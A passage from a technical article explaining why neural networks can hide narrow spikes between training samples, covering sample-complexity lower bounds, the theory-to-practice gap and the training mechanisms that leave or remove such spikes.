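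3. Each of the remaining hidden layers applies the function tanh(a · x), with a greater than 1. This drives positive values up towards a fixed point x*, where tanh(a · x*) = x*, and negative values down towards −x*.
4. The output layer adds x* and multiplies by c. The output is then at least c · x* in the inner cube and close to zero outside the larger one.

The third stage does the sharpening. For a = 2, the fixed point x* is about 0.9575. Suppose the second hidden layer produces 0.01 at an input inside the bump and −0.01 at one outside it. Leaving out the final multiplication by c, the outputs would be:

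| Sharpening layers | Output inside the bump | Output outside the bump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9675 | 0.9475 |
| 5 | 1.26 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 1.91 | 0.0011 |
| 20 | 1.915 | 0.00000000002 |

At first each layer roughly doubles a value's distance from zero. Once the value is near a fixed point, each further layer reduces the remaining distance by a factor of about six. The tail never reaches zero, but it shrinks exponentially with the number of layers.

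Unlike in a ReLU network, extra layers in a tanh network cannot raise the bump above about 2c, because tanh never exceeds 1, but they allow it to be narrower at the same height. A smooth hump is nearly flat at its peak, so halving the bump's width reduces the difference that the layers must amplify to a quarter of its size. Each additional layer therefore allows the bump to be narrower by a factor of only about the square root of a.

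Grohs and Trödler illustrate their theorem with a network that has fifteen inputs, twelve layers of weights, 45 units per hidden layer, and no weight above 2. They set the precision threshold at 10⁻⁶⁹. With these values, each sharpening layer applies tanh(90x), and the theorem's conditions allow a bump in a cube with a half-width of about 0.000004. The bump's values stay below the threshold outside this cube and are at least about 2 in an inner cube about a tenth as wide.

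They use such bumps to prove lower bounds on the number of samples learning requires, as Berner and colleagues do with the ReLU bumps. Their proof assumes only that the learner receives zero in place of any value below the threshold. If the learner received exact values, the bump would slightly change the value at every sample.

Ordinary computers easily satisfy the assumption. In double precision, tanh(90) rounds to exactly 1, so the final addition outside the bump gives exactly zero. The assumption does not cover rounding inside the network, which matters for a bump this narrow. The second hidden layer has to detect differences of about 10⁻¹² between numbers close to 1. Double precision can resolve these differences, but single-precision rounding errors would be about 100,000 times as large, and the sharpening layers would amplify those errors instead.

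## Why a finite number of samples cannot rule out a spike

A network of modest size can have a tall, narrow spike in its output. A researcher who knows only that the target is a network of this kind has to use samples to find out whether it has a spike. Random samples are likely to miss a small region, and even carefully placed samples must leave some region empty when there are more places for a spike than samples.

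### The chance of missing a region

Suppose that m samples fall independently and uniformly over the domain, and that a spike occupies a region of volume v. Each sample lands outside the region with probability 1 − v, so all of them do with probability

(1 − v)^m.

In ten dimensions, a cube of side 0.2 has a volume of 0.2¹⁰, about one ten-millionth. One million samples all miss it about 90 percent of the time, although it spans a fifth of the domain in every direction.

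| Inputs | Volume of a cube of side 0.2 | Chance that a million samples miss it | Samples for a 95 percent chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | practically zero | 14 |
| 5 | 0.00032 | practically zero | 9,400 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | 90 percent | 29 million |
| 15 | 0.00000000003 | 99.997 percent | 91 billion |

The bump that Berner and colleagues construct is harder to hit than one would expect from the table, because it fills only a diamond-shaped region inside its cube. In ten dimensions, this region takes up less than one three-millionth of the cube's volume, and the chance that at least one of a million samples lands in it is about one in 35 million.

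The formula assumes that the region's position does not depend on the samples. This is true of a spike in the target, which exists before anyone draws a sample, but not of a spike in the model when the samples are its training points. Training reduces the error at those points, so the remaining errors tend to lie between them. Fresh test points avoid this problem. If a million of them reveal no large error, a tester can be 95 percent confident that large errors affect fewer than about three in a million inputs from the same distribution, though the test does not limit how large those errors can be.

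### More hats than samples

Even carefully chosen sample points cannot rule out a spike. The ten-dimensional domain has room for 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 separate cubes of side 0.2. Each sample can lie inside only one of them, so a million samples leave at least 8,765,625 cubes empty.

Berner and colleagues use this kind of count in a proof about learning. With a single input and 100 samples, we can divide the interval into 400 equal pieces and place in each a triangular hat of height h that is zero outside that piece. The target is either zero everywhere or one of these hats, pointing up or down. The hats do not overlap, so 100 samples can fall inside at most 100 of them.

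If the target is one of the other 300 hats, every sample value is zero, as it would be for the zero function. A learner, meaning any procedure that turns samples into a model, must therefore return the same model whether the hat points up, points down or is absent. The upward and downward hats differ by 2h at the peak, so the model's value there is wrong by at least h for at least one of them.

An adaptive learner chooses each point based on the values at the earlier ones. This helps when a function slopes towards its peak, but each hat here is zero outside its own piece, so values elsewhere don't show where it is. When the target is zero, the learner gets only zeros and samples a particular sequence of 100 points. If the target is instead one of the 300 hats that those points miss, the learner gets the same zeros and samples the same points, so it can't distinguish that hat from the zero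 function.

Choosing the points at random does not help either. Every draw of 100 points misses at least 300 of the 400 hats, so at least one hat is missed by at least 75 percent of the draws. The average error is then at least 0.75h for some target. Berner and colleagues also allow the number of samples to vary at random around an average of m. At least half the time, the learner uses no more than 2m samples and misses at least half of the 4m hats, so its average error is at least h/4.

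The argument still holds if the learner observes the target's derivatives as well as its values, because a hat's derivatives are also zero outside its piece. Berner and colleagues point out that the argument therefore applies to physics-informed neural networks, which solve differential equations.

### How many samples a guarantee requires

In d dimensions, the domain has room for about (M/2)^d separate bumps of half-width 1/M. If the size of the weights is limited, narrower bumps must be lower, so only bumps above a certain width can cause an error of size ε. Halving ε allows bumps half as wide, and 2^d times as many of these fit in the domain.

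The main theorem of Berner and colleagues covers all ReLU networks with d inputs, L layers of weights (at least three), up to 3d units in each hidden layer, and no weight or bias above c in absolute value. If a learner can reconstruct every one of them to within ε at every input, the number of samples m must satisfy

m ≥ (Ω / (32 · d · ε))^d, where Ω = c^L · (3d)^(L−1) / 48.

For an accuracy of 1/1024, this becomes

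m ≥ (2 · c^L · (3d)^(L−2))^d.

Berner and colleagues work out the case of fifteen inputs, seven layers of weights and no weight above 2. Their networks have only 11,116 weights and biases. The expression in brackets is then about 47 billion, and its fifteenth power is about 10¹⁶⁰. They note that this exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe, usually put at around 10⁸⁰.

Berner and colleagues also prove an upper bound of the same type. Their method divides the domain into a grid of small cubes, samples the centre of each, and uses that value throughout the cube. The error is at most the Lipschitz constant times the distance from the centre to a corner. In the example, the method needs at most about 10²⁴³ samples. The lower and upper bounds depend in the same way on ε, c and L, but differ by a factor that depends on the number of inputs. Berner and colleagues conjecture that neither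 bound is optimal.

This theorem does not cover networks with one hidden layer, but some of them are also hard to learn. *Toward L∞ Recovery of Nonlinear Functions* (Dong and Ma, 2023) notes that even a single ReLU unit with a bias can be hard to learn if the inputs lie on a sphere. The unit ReLU(w · x − 0.5), where w has length 1, is nonzero only on a cap around w. In 100 dimensions the cap covers about one twenty-millionth of the sphere, so a million random samples have a 95 percent chance of all missing it.

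Dong and Ma also prove a lower bound for networks with one hidden layer, infinitely many units and no biases. Up to a constant factor, the number of samples must be at least

(0.002 / (ε · d^(7/4)))^(d/2).

The bound grows quickly only when the expression in brackets is above 1. In fifteen dimensions, that requires an accuracy finer than about 0.000017, so the bound gives little information about the accuracies most users need.

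### How much of the cost comes from steepness

The grid method assumes only that a network's slopes are limited, so it works equally well for any function with the same Lipschitz constant. This raises the question of how much of the 10¹⁶⁰-sample figure is due to the ordinary difficulty of learning steep functions.

The packing argument also gives the number of samples needed. If a function's slope can be as large as K, a cone of height ε fits into a cube of side 2ε/K, and the domain has room for (K/(2ε))^d such cubes. A learner needs at least that many samples to reach an accuracy of ε for every function this steep. The table compares the two requirements for fifteen inputs, seven layers of weights, 45 units per hidden layer and an accuracy of 1/1024. In the last two rows, the limit applies to the square root of the sum of squared weights in each layer, and separately to the biases.

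| Limit on each layer | Bound on the Lipschitz constant | Samples needed for all such networks, by the theorem | Samples needed for all functions this steep |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight above 2 | 4 trillion | at least 10¹⁶⁰ | at least 10²³⁰ |
| Norm at most 9.5 | 7 million | at least 10⁸⁷ | at least 10¹⁴³ |
| Norm at most 2 | 128 | at least 10¹⁶ | at least 10⁷² |

In each row, the theorem requires far fewer samples than learning a general function of the same steepness would. Steepness alone therefore more than explains why 10¹⁶⁰ is so large, so the number is not evidence that networks are unusually hard to learn.

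The theorem is notable because it requires an enormous number of samples even for a small class of networks. Such a requirement is unsurprising for the class of all steep functions, which is infinite-dimensional, but the networks in the example have only 11,116 adjustable numbers. For a polynomial in one variable with 11,116 coefficients, 11,116 distinct samples determine every coefficient, however steep the polynomial is. Knowing that the target is a small network does not reduce the number of samples in the same way, because a small network can have an isolated bump at any position.

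The theorem is much weaker when the weights are tightly limited and the required accuracy is modest. If the weights have a norm of at most 2 and the required accuracy is 0.01, the strongest version of the bound requires only about 460 samples, which is fewer than the number of weights. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that under stronger limits the exponential growth appears only for very small ε. Their bounds do not show whether networks with tightly limited weights are much easier to learn than other functions with a Lipschitz constant of 128.

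However, a norm limit of 2 is strict. The middle row uses a limit of 9.5, which is a typical norm at the start of training. Networks within that limit can have outputs in the millions, so an absolute accuracy of 1/1024 is a very strict requirement for the class as a whole.

### Why average accuracy needs fewer samples

If a model's errors are limited in size but large on average, the model must be wrong over a substantial part of the domain. With enough random samples, some are likely to land in that part and reveal the errors.

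Suppose the target is one of the networks with 11,116 weights and biases, each stored in 32 bits. There are 2³⁵⁵⁷¹² such networks. Call a network bad if it differs from the target by more than 0.1 on at least 1 percent of the inputs. The probability that a particular bad network matches m random samples to within 0.1 is at most 0.99^m. With 25 million samples, this bound is so small that its sum over all 2³⁵⁵⁷¹² networks is still negligible. Almost certainly, then, any network that matches the samples to within 0.1 also matches the target to within 0.1 on more than 99 percent of the inputs.

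With the same number of samples, the network could still have a spike in the remaining 1 percent. Reducing that share to one billionth would take ten million times as many samples. Standard learning theory makes such counts precise, and Berner and colleagues use it to explain why the number of samples needed for L2 accuracy need not grow exponentially with the number of inputs. They add that finding a network that fits the samples may be computationally infeasible, a difficulty that neither this count nor their lower bounds take into account.

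### The theory-to-practice gap

Approximation theory often shows that a small network can reproduce a function very accurately. Adcock and Dexter used the term "theory-to-practice gap" for the difference between this accuracy and what training achieved in their experiments. In *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) prove that some of this gap is unavoidable for any method that relies on samples.

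They consider functions that networks approximate at a rate α. This means that for every n, some network with at most n nonzero weights comes within n^(−α) of the function at every input. If n samples were enough to determine n weights, a learner could achieve an error of about m^(−α) from m samples. For a constant limit on the size of the weights and a maximum of ℓ layers (at least three), Grohs and Voigtlaender show that the best guaranteed worst-case error instead shrinks at the rate

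(1/d) · α / (α + ⌊ℓ/2⌋),

where ⌊ℓ/2⌋ is ℓ/2 rounded down. This rate never exceeds 1/d, however large α is. Take ten inputs, three layers and α = 10. Halving the error requires a network with only 7 percent more weights, but about 2,000 times as many samples. If the number of layers is unlimited, the guaranteed rate falls to zero.

For classical smooth functions, there is no comparable gap. Methods based on samples approximate them at the same rate in the number of samples as polynomials do in the number of coefficients.

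Grohs and Voigtlaender conclude that deep learning is unsuitable for problems that need high accuracy at every input, if the user knows only that networks can approximate the target well. This condition matters because in many scientific problems the user knows more. They find that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, does not change their conclusion. Their rates describe what happens as the number of samples grows without limit, and give no figure for a particular network. Berner and colleagues meant their explicit theorem to supply such figures.

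Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, extend the result to every Lp error and simplify the proof. They place one hat at random instead of counting many. For any N sample points, with probability at least 1/2, a random location differs from each of them by more than N^(−1/d)/4 in at least one coordinate. With a million samples in ten dimensions, that distance is about 0.06. A hat that fits inside the resulting empty cube is zero at every sample point.

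The best guaranteed rate for the Lp error is therefore at most

1/p + 1/d.

For the L2 error with ten inputs, the limit is 0.6. The earlier L2 bound was 1.5 for any number of inputs, so the new one is much tighter. At a rate of 0.6, halving the error takes at least 3.2 times as many samples, compared with four times for simple random averaging (a rate of 0.5). For the worst-case error, 1/p is zero and the limit is again 1/d. Grohs and colleagues leave open whether their bound is the best possible.

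The same argument applies to operator learning, in which the input is itself a function, such as the initial state of a fluid. A neural operator typically reduces this function to a list of d numbers and passes them to an ordinary network. Because d can be arbitrarily large, the limit of 1/p + 1/d falls to 1/p. For the worst-case error over a convex, compact and infinite-dimensional set of input functions, the limit is zero, so no method can guarantee an error below a constant times N^(−β) for any positive β. Slower convergence, such as logarithmic convergence, remains possible. The result covers two widely used designs, deep operator networks and Fourier neural operators.

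### Tanh networks in finite precision

A bump in a tanh network leaves some trace in every sample, but Grohs and Trödler show that the trace can be too small to use. For the class of networks in their fifteen-input example, they prove that any learner with up to 10⁷¹ samples has an expected worst-case error of at least 0.49 on some network. The bump's height is close to 2, and the error bound is about a quarter of that for the same reason as the h/4 in the packing argument.

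Adding samples, up to the permitted number, does not reduce this error, because a tanh bump, unlike a ReLU bump, can fit into the narrower gaps between them without becoming lower.

The result depends on the assumption that the learner receives values below 10⁻⁶⁹ as zero. Without this assumption, a learner could in principle detect the bump, but only from differences of at most 2 × 10⁻⁶⁹ between sample values. Grohs and Trödler therefore also describe their result as a stability result, meaning that any method that distinguished these networks would be extremely sensitive to tiny changes in the data.

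Double precision can store positive numbers down to about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so it would not round an output of 10⁻⁷⁰ to zero, even though that is below the threshold of 10⁻⁶⁹. Grohs and Trödler address this with a version of the example that has a threshold of 10⁻³⁰⁶ and allows 10¹³ samples, which is far fewer but still more than most users could collect. They also observe that a network can add a constant to its output. If that constant is near 1, double precision loses any change smaller than about 10⁻¹⁶, so a much larger tail would go undetected.

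### What the theorems do not establish

These lower bounds all concern the worst target in a class. Each learner fails to reproduce some network, but different learners may fail on different networks. Berner and colleagues leave open whether failure is typical. Their experiment with random teacher networks suggests that the failure can be mild, at least for networks with one input.

The theorems also do not imply that training creates spikes. In the packing argument, a learning algorithm whose samples are all zero may return a perfectly flat model and still be wrong, because the spike is in the target function. Berner and colleagues write that well-trained networks can exhibit such bumps, citing their own plot of a network trained on a smooth function. But the theorem cannot explain the network's error in that plot, because the target has no narrow spikes for the samples to miss.

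The argument applies to a spike in the model when a tester can query the trained network but cannot see its weights. The network is then the unknown function, and a spike could lie between any finite set of queried points. Berner and colleagues similarly conclude that an attacker who tries to copy a network from its answers, known as model extraction, cannot guarantee without further knowledge that the copy is accurate everywhere.

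### Targets that samples can determine

The packing argument fails for classes of functions that cannot be flat in one place and have a bump in another, such as polynomials of limited degree. A polynomial in one variable with degree below m that is zero at m different points is zero everywhere, so two polynomials of degree below m that agree at m different sample points are identical. Berner and colleagues note that similar results hold for polynomials in several variables if most of the coefficients are zero.

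A researcher who knows that a polynomial approximates the target well can fit the polynomial first and then build a network that reproduces it. Unlike ordinary deep learning, this fixes most of the network's weights in advance. The positions of the samples also matter. Grohs and Trödler recall that highly accurate reconstruction of analytic functions from evenly spaced points is necessarily unstable, whereas Chebyshev points, which cluster near the ends of the interval, allow both accuracy and stability.

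Dong and Ma obtain a positive result for targets drawn from a Gaussian random field on a sphere, which is a random function whose values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. The field has no preferred direction. Any such function is a sum of spherical harmonics, which play the same role on a sphere as sine waves do on a line. Harmonics of higher degree k vary faster.

A single component of high degree can be very spiky. In fifteen dimensions, the largest value of a component of degree 20 can be about 30,000 times its L2 norm. The ratio gets this large only when the component's many parts reinforce one another at one point, which rarely happens in a random component. Dong and Ma's bound implies that the ratio for a random component is below about 185 with 99 percent probability.

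If the components also shrink fast enough as the degree rises, the sum of all those above some moderate degree is small at every input, and the learner can ignore it. The rest is a low-degree polynomial, whose worst-case error is at most a moderate multiple of its L2 error. The learner can therefore simply fit a low-degree polynomial to random samples by least squares, and a fit that is accurate on average will also be accurate at every input. The number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the dimension and with 1/ε, even when the sample values are noisy.

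This result depends on the target being random. Dong and Ma show that if an adversary chooses the components, the number of samples needed can again grow faster than any polynomial, even if the components shrink at the same rate. Their general theorem also requires at least 322 dimensions for the fastest rate of shrinkage it covers, and more for slower rates. A real target may not resemble a draw from such a field. If it has a single sharp feature, such as a sudden change in a small range of conditions, its components line up at that feature, which is unlikely in a random draw.

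## How training leaves, creates or removes spikes between samples

The training loss depends only on a network's outputs at the samples, so gradient descent does not change any part of the network that has no effect on those outputs. A spike between samples can therefore survive training. Whether a spike forms depends on the starting weights, penalties on the weights, noise in the data and the step size.

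### Units that no sample activates

Take a network with one input, two hidden layers and six samples, at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. One unit in the second hidden layer computes

s(x) = ReLU(10 · ReLU(x − 0.4) − 20 · ReLU(x − 0.5) + 10 · ReLU(x − 0.6) − 0.5).

This unit is positive only between 0.45 and 0.55, where there are no samples. The output layer multiplies it by a weight v and adds the result to the rest of the network's output. The derivative of the mean squared error with respect to v is

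(2/6) · Σ (model(xᵢ) − target(xᵢ)) · s(xᵢ).

Since s is zero at all six samples, the derivative is zero, however badly the rest of the network fits. The spike's height is 1 when v is 2 and 1,000 when v is 2,000, but the loss is the same.

The derivatives with respect to the unit's own weights and bias are also zero, because each term has as a factor the slope of the ReLU at a sample, which is zero wherever the unit is off. The same holds for the three first-layer units if they feed no other unit. Adam does not help, because its updates use running averages of past gradients, which are zero if the gradient has always been zero.

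A network with one hidden layer cannot isolate a spike in this way. Each of its units is active on one side of a corner or, with several inputs, of a plane. If no sample activates the unit, all the samples lie on the other side, and so does every point between them. A spike between two samples must therefore consist of units that are active at samples further along. Their gradients are generally nonzero until the network fits those samples exactly. After that, every gradient in the network is zero, whether or not the spike is there.

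The zero gradient explains why a spike survives but not how it arises, since training can neither shrink nor enlarge such a spike. The spike may come from the random starting weights, or from a stage of training when the unit was still active at some sample. If the first-layer units also feed other parts of the network, the spike may be a side effect of training adjusting those units to improve the fit elsewhere, which can move, widen or sharpen it.

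### What weight decay changes

Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, including those whose data gradient is zero. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, a common form of decay multiplies each weight by 0.99999 per step, so a weight that nothing else changes halves in about 69,000 steps.

The spike in the example disappears faster than its weights do. If weight decay also applies to the biases, the second-layer unit's input falls faster than its threshold. By the time the weights and biases have halved, the unit is off everywhere, so the spike is gone. If weight decay applies only to the weights, the corners move right. After the weights have shrunk by a tenth, the spike covers the sample at 0.6, so it affects the loss and training can correct it.

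Adcock and Dexter used Adam without weight decay for their main experiments. They also trained networks with ten layers of 100 units each on the smooth target with K = 1, using AdamW, a version of Adam that includes weight decay. A small decay coefficient gave the same accuracy as Adam, while larger ones made the networks less accurate and slower to train. They measured accuracy by the average L2 error, so the comparison does not show whether weight decay removed any spikes.

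### Slow learning of rapid variation

Gradient descent tends to learn the slowly varying parts of a target before the rapidly varying ones, a tendency known as spectral bias. *Approximation results for Gradient Descent trained Shallow Neural Networks in 1d* (Gentile and Welper, 2022) analyses a case where the rates are explicit. The network has one input and one hidden layer of m units. Each unit has a fixed output weight of 1/√m or −1/√m, and training moves only the corners.

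While the corners stay close to their starting positions, the error behaves approximately like a sum of independent sine waves. Training shrinks each wave at a rate inversely proportional to the square of its frequency, so a wave with ten times the frequency takes 100 times as long to learn. A wave with humps 0.0001 wide, the same width as the base of the narrow triangle in the earlier example, takes about 180 million times as long as one of the lowest-frequency waves, whose humps are about 1.3 wide. Gradient descent would therefore take an extremely long time to build such a spike from scratch.

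Training removes errors at the same rates, so the high-frequency components of a spike present at the start also fade slowly, even though the loss in this analysis covers every input. With a finite number of samples, the spike may not affect the loss at all.

The analysis also assumes a network that could hardly form a tall, narrow spike anyway, because with m units its slope can never exceed √m. A slope of 20,000 would take at least 400 million units. Gentile and Welper's guarantee concerns the L2 error and assumes infinitely many samples and continuous-time gradient descent. These rates may not apply to deep networks that train all their weights, because such networks can multiply slopes from layer to layer.

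### The cheapest network through the samples

A penalty on large weights favours some interpolating networks over others. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, identify the functions it favours when the network has one input and one hidden layer. They define the cost of a network as half the sum of its squared weights, leaving out the biases. With no limit on the number of units, the lowest cost of representing a function f is

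max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)| ).

For a piecewise linear function, the integral is the sum of the absolute changes in slope at its corners. A hat of height h and base w changes slope by 2h/w, 4h/w and 2h/w, so its integral is 8h/w. With a height of 1 and a base of 0.0001, the integral is 80,000. The integral for Adcock and Dexter's entire target with K = 10 is only about 7,400, although the target oscillates 32 times.

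Savarese and colleagues prove that a linear spline, which joins neighbouring samples with straight lines, has the lowest penalty of any function that passes through the samples. Any smooth curve through two neighbouring samples must somewhere have the same slope as the line between them, so its slope must change at least as much in total as the spline's. A spike between two samples adds changes in slope without improving the fit.

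The theorem assumes that biases are not penalized, that there are enough units (about as many as samples), and that training finds the lowest possible value of its objective. In a small test, Savarese and colleagues trained networks of 20 and 100 units on ten samples with a weak penalty. Both reached the lowest value but computed different functions, because the spline is generally not the only function that minimizes the objective. A curve whose slope changes gradually can have the same objective value as one whose slope changes at a corner.

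Joshi and colleagues show that the networks that fit the samples with the smallest weight norm can leave the linear spline only between neighbouring samples where the spline bends the same way at both. There, the network stays within the triangle formed by the line between the two samples and the extensions of the lines on either side.

With noiseless samples of a smooth target, neighbouring lines have similar slopes and the triangles are small. For the target in Berner and colleagues' plot, the triangle in the largest typical gap is about 0.04 high. Their trained network had a worst-case error of 0.19, so it was probably not close to a minimum-cost network of this kind. It had 21 hidden layers, and the theorem does not cover networks that deep.

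*A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie et al., 2019) extends the formula for the weight penalty to several inputs. The extended formula uses higher derivatives as the number of inputs grows, but making a bump ten times narrower in every direction, at the same height, always multiplies its penalty by ten. This is because each unit's incoming weights must be ten times as large for the same outgoing weight. A penalty on the weights therefore discourages narrow bumps in many dimensions too, but it grows only in proportion to 1/width, while the bump's volume shrinks exponentially with the number of inputs.

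All these results concern the minimum of a penalised problem. Joshi and colleagues note that gradient descent is related to a preference for small weights even without weight decay, but that this preference is not well understood for regression with ReLU networks.

### Overshoots caused by noisy labels

Noise can make the triangles between samples very tall. Suppose the target is zero and four neighbouring samples have noisy labels:

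| Sample position | Label |
|---|---|
| 0.100 | −1 |
| 0.101 | 1 |
| 0.111 | 1 |
| 0.112 | −1 |

The spline stays at 1 between the middle two samples. The network that Joshi and colleagues study continues upwards from 0.101 at a slope of 2,000, reaches 11 at 0.106, and comes back down to 1 at 0.111. (This requires the spline to bend the other way at the two outer samples.)

The overshoot's penalty is no larger than the spline's, because the spline reduces its slope by 2,000 at each of two corners and the overshoot reduces its slope by 4,000 at one. If the penalty includes the biases, as in the problem Joshi and colleagues analyse, the single corner has a slightly smaller penalty and the overshoot becomes the only solution. They also cite earlier experiments in which gradient descent produced spikes like these.

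The spike's height is proportional to the gap it occupies divided by the longer of the two neighbouring gaps. For a spike to be H times as tall as the noise, both neighbouring gaps must therefore be about H times shorter than its own. For random samples, the chance of this is roughly 1/H², so the height of the tallest of n possible spikes grows roughly as √n. With a million samples, the tallest would be about 1,000 times as tall as the noise.

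This also explains why the average of |error|ᵖ stays bounded only for p below 2. Spikes of height H contribute about Hᵖ · 1/H² to the average. For p = 2 this contribution does not shrink as H grows, so each further range of heights adds a similar amount. On an evenly spaced grid, neighbouring gaps are equal, and an overshoot is at most twice as high as the curve would be without it.

Errors can also be large near the ends of the interval, where the outermost lines continue beyond the first and last samples. If the first two samples are very close together, the line through them can be extremely steep. Joshi and colleagues prove that such training sets, though rare, make the L1 error infinite when averaged over all possible training sets, even though the L1 error of a typical network stays moderate.

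### Flat minima and units at the edge of the data

The step size of gradient descent also limits which networks it can settle on. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature λ in some direction, a step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by |1 − ηλ|. If λ exceeds 2/η, this factor is greater than 1 and training moves away from the minimum, so training can settle only at minima whose largest curvature is at most 2/η, called flat or stable minima.

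Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, examine what flatness implies for networks with one hidden layer. Let aⱼ be the size of unit j, meaning its outgoing weight times the length of its vector of incoming weights. If every input lies within a distance R of the origin, then at a flat minimum

Σ |aⱼ| · gⱼ ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + (R + 1) · √(2 · loss),

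where the loss is half the mean squared error. The factor gⱼ is the product of three quantities:

- the square of the share of samples that activate the unit;
- the average distance by which those samples exceed the unit's threshold;
- √(1 + r²), where r is the distance of their average position from the origin.

(For a unit that is active on most samples, the same product for the inactive side may be smaller and then replaces it.)

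The limit on a unit's size depends on the square of the share of samples that activate it, so the limit is very loose for rarely active units. For example, with a step size of 0.9, zero training loss and inputs within a distance of 1 from the origin, the limit is about 8 for a unit that half the samples activate with an average excess of 0.3. It is about 43 million if only one sample in 1,000 activates the unit, with an excess of 0.01. For a unit that no sample activates, g is zero and there is no limit, so flatness does not restrict the silent units described above.

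In a network with one hidden layer, such rarely active units must lie near the edge of the data. If samples are spread evenly over a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, a unit whose threshold plane lies at distance t from the centre has a g of roughly (1 − t)^(d + 2). At t = 0.9, g is about 0.001 in one dimension and 10⁻¹² in ten. The edge also matters more in high dimensions, because most of the ball's volume lies near its surface and the number of separate directions in which a unit can cut off a small cap grows exponentially with d.

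Liang and colleagues use these caps to prove that the guarantees weaken exponentially with dimension. They place a unit on each of many separate caps and let it reach its full height there. These units satisfy the flatness limit by activating on fewer inputs, so they don't have to become lower as they narrow, as Berner and colleagues' bumps do. Some flat minima have a gap between training error and average test error that shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)), where n is the number of samples and d is the input dimension. When d = 10, halving this gap takes at least 45 times as many samples. For networks with small weights, the known rate is about n^(−1/4) in any dimension, so 16 times as many samples are enough.

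Liang and colleagues also observed rarely active units when they trained a network of 2,048 units on 512 noisy samples of a linear function with ten inputs. With a step size of 0.9 and no weight decay, each unit was active on at most 10 percent of the samples but kept large weights, a pattern they call neural shattering. With a step size of 0.01 and weight decay, all units stayed active and their weights stayed small. The runs differ in both step size and weight decay, so they do not show how much weight decay contributed.

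The experiment does not demonstrate hidden spikes either. A unit near the ten percent limit is active on about 51 of the 512 samples, so it still affects the loss at many points. The theorems concern average error and cover plain gradient descent on networks with one hidden layer. In deeper networks, a unit can be inactive on every sample without lying at the edge of the data, as in the example with six samples. Liang and colleagues leave deeper networks to future work.

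### Spikes centred on the samples

Narrow spikes help when a model fits noise with a spike at each training sample, as in the work of Haas and colleagues. If each of n spikes is about 1/n wide, together they cover a fixed share of the domain, and the average error does not fall as n grows. The error falls only if the spike width shrinks faster than 1/n.

Haas and colleagues prove a version of this for kernel regression, which corresponds to training certain infinitely wide networks. If a function fits the noisy labels more closely than the target does, and its norm (a measure of its roughness) is not much larger than that of the method's own interpolant, then its average squared error stays above a fixed fraction of the noise variance, however many samples there are. Fitting the noise while staying accurate on average therefore requires very steep spikes, which a Lipschitz limit would prevent.

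Their modified activation function, a ReLU plus a small, rapid sine wave, provides this steepness. In one experiment, they trained a network with it and then put the same weights into an ordinary ReLU network. The spikes disappeared and the smooth part remained. There is no comparable way to remove an accidental spike from an ordinary ReLU network, where the units that form the spike may also contribute to the rest of the function.

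Guan (2024), in *How Can Deep Neural Networks Fail Even with Global Optima?*, constructs the opposite extreme, a network that fits every sample and is wrong almost everywhere else. For one input, it computes

Σ yᵢ · ReLU(hatᵢ(x) − b) / (1 − b),

where hatᵢ is a hat of height 1 centred on sample i and yᵢ is that sample's label. At each sample the output is exactly right. As b approaches 1, only the tips of the hats remain, and the output is zero nearly everywhere.

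A network can have zero training loss and still be inaccurate between samples, even when there are far more samples than units. For a two-class problem with a million samples on a square grid, Guan builds such a network with only 4,002 units in the first hidden layer and two in the second. But Guan chose the weights by hand and does not show that training would find them. And almost any new test point would reveal the errors.

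### Rounding error

Rounding to single precision causes a relative error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which matters when large values nearly cancel. In the three-unit hat with slopes of 20,000, contributions of up to 4,000 cancel to zero at x = 0.6, and rounding can leave an error of about 0.0001. An error of 0.06 would require contributions of about a million.

Adcock and Dexter's network with 800 units per layer could have had contributions of this size, because its starting weights made signals grow by a factor of about a million over 20 layers. If the signals stayed that large after training, rounding alone could produce visible errors. The network with 200 units per layer had starting weights that kept signals at roughly the same size, so its rounding errors should be closer to a millionth unless training made the signals much larger. Because rounding errors vary irregularly from one input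 to the next, they would usually look like jitter over a wide range of inputs instead of a single spike.

Rounding can also affect training. If an update is too small compared with the weight, the stored weight doesn't change, and training may stop short of a better solution. Any spike in the resulting network would be a real part of the function it computes, even though higher precision during training might have prevented it.

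### Which mechanism could explain the published spikes

Label noise is an unlikely cause of the spike that Adcock and Dexter found near x = 0.2334, because their data were noiseless. The network missed its samples by about 0.0007 on average, and this error could act like noise. With 1,000 samples, the tallest overshoot would be roughly 30 times this error, or about 0.02, which would be barely visible on a plot of a target that ranges over about 3 units. This estimate is rough because it is based on the behaviour of networks with one hidden layer.

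The results on flat minima don't explain this spike well either. The spike lies well inside the interval, where flatness does limit the units of a network with one hidden layer. Adcock and Dexter also used Adam instead of plain gradient descent.

Most plausibly, a feature formed early in training, or was present in the starting weights, and then lost its effect on the loss. The network had 20 hidden layers, far more weights than samples and no weight decay, so it could hold such a feature and nothing in the training procedure would remove it. The same explanation could apply to the 21-layer network of Berner and colleagues, whose double-precision arithmetic makes rounding an unlikely cause. There is no direct evidence for this explanation in either network. For the 800-unit network, oversized starting weights and rounding are both credible causes.

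To test whether a spike is a rounding error in the network's output, a researcher could convert the trained single-precision weights to double precision, without retraining, and evaluate the network again at closely spaced inputs around the spike. The conversion does not change the function that the weights define, because every single-precision number has an exact double-precision equivalent. If the spike keeps the same height and width, it is part of the learned function, and if it vanishes, it came from rounding during evaluation.

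If the spike remains, the researcher could look for units that are active inside it but at none of the training samples. Setting the outputs of those units to zero would not change the training loss. If this also removed the spike, it would confirm that the loss could not have affected the spike.

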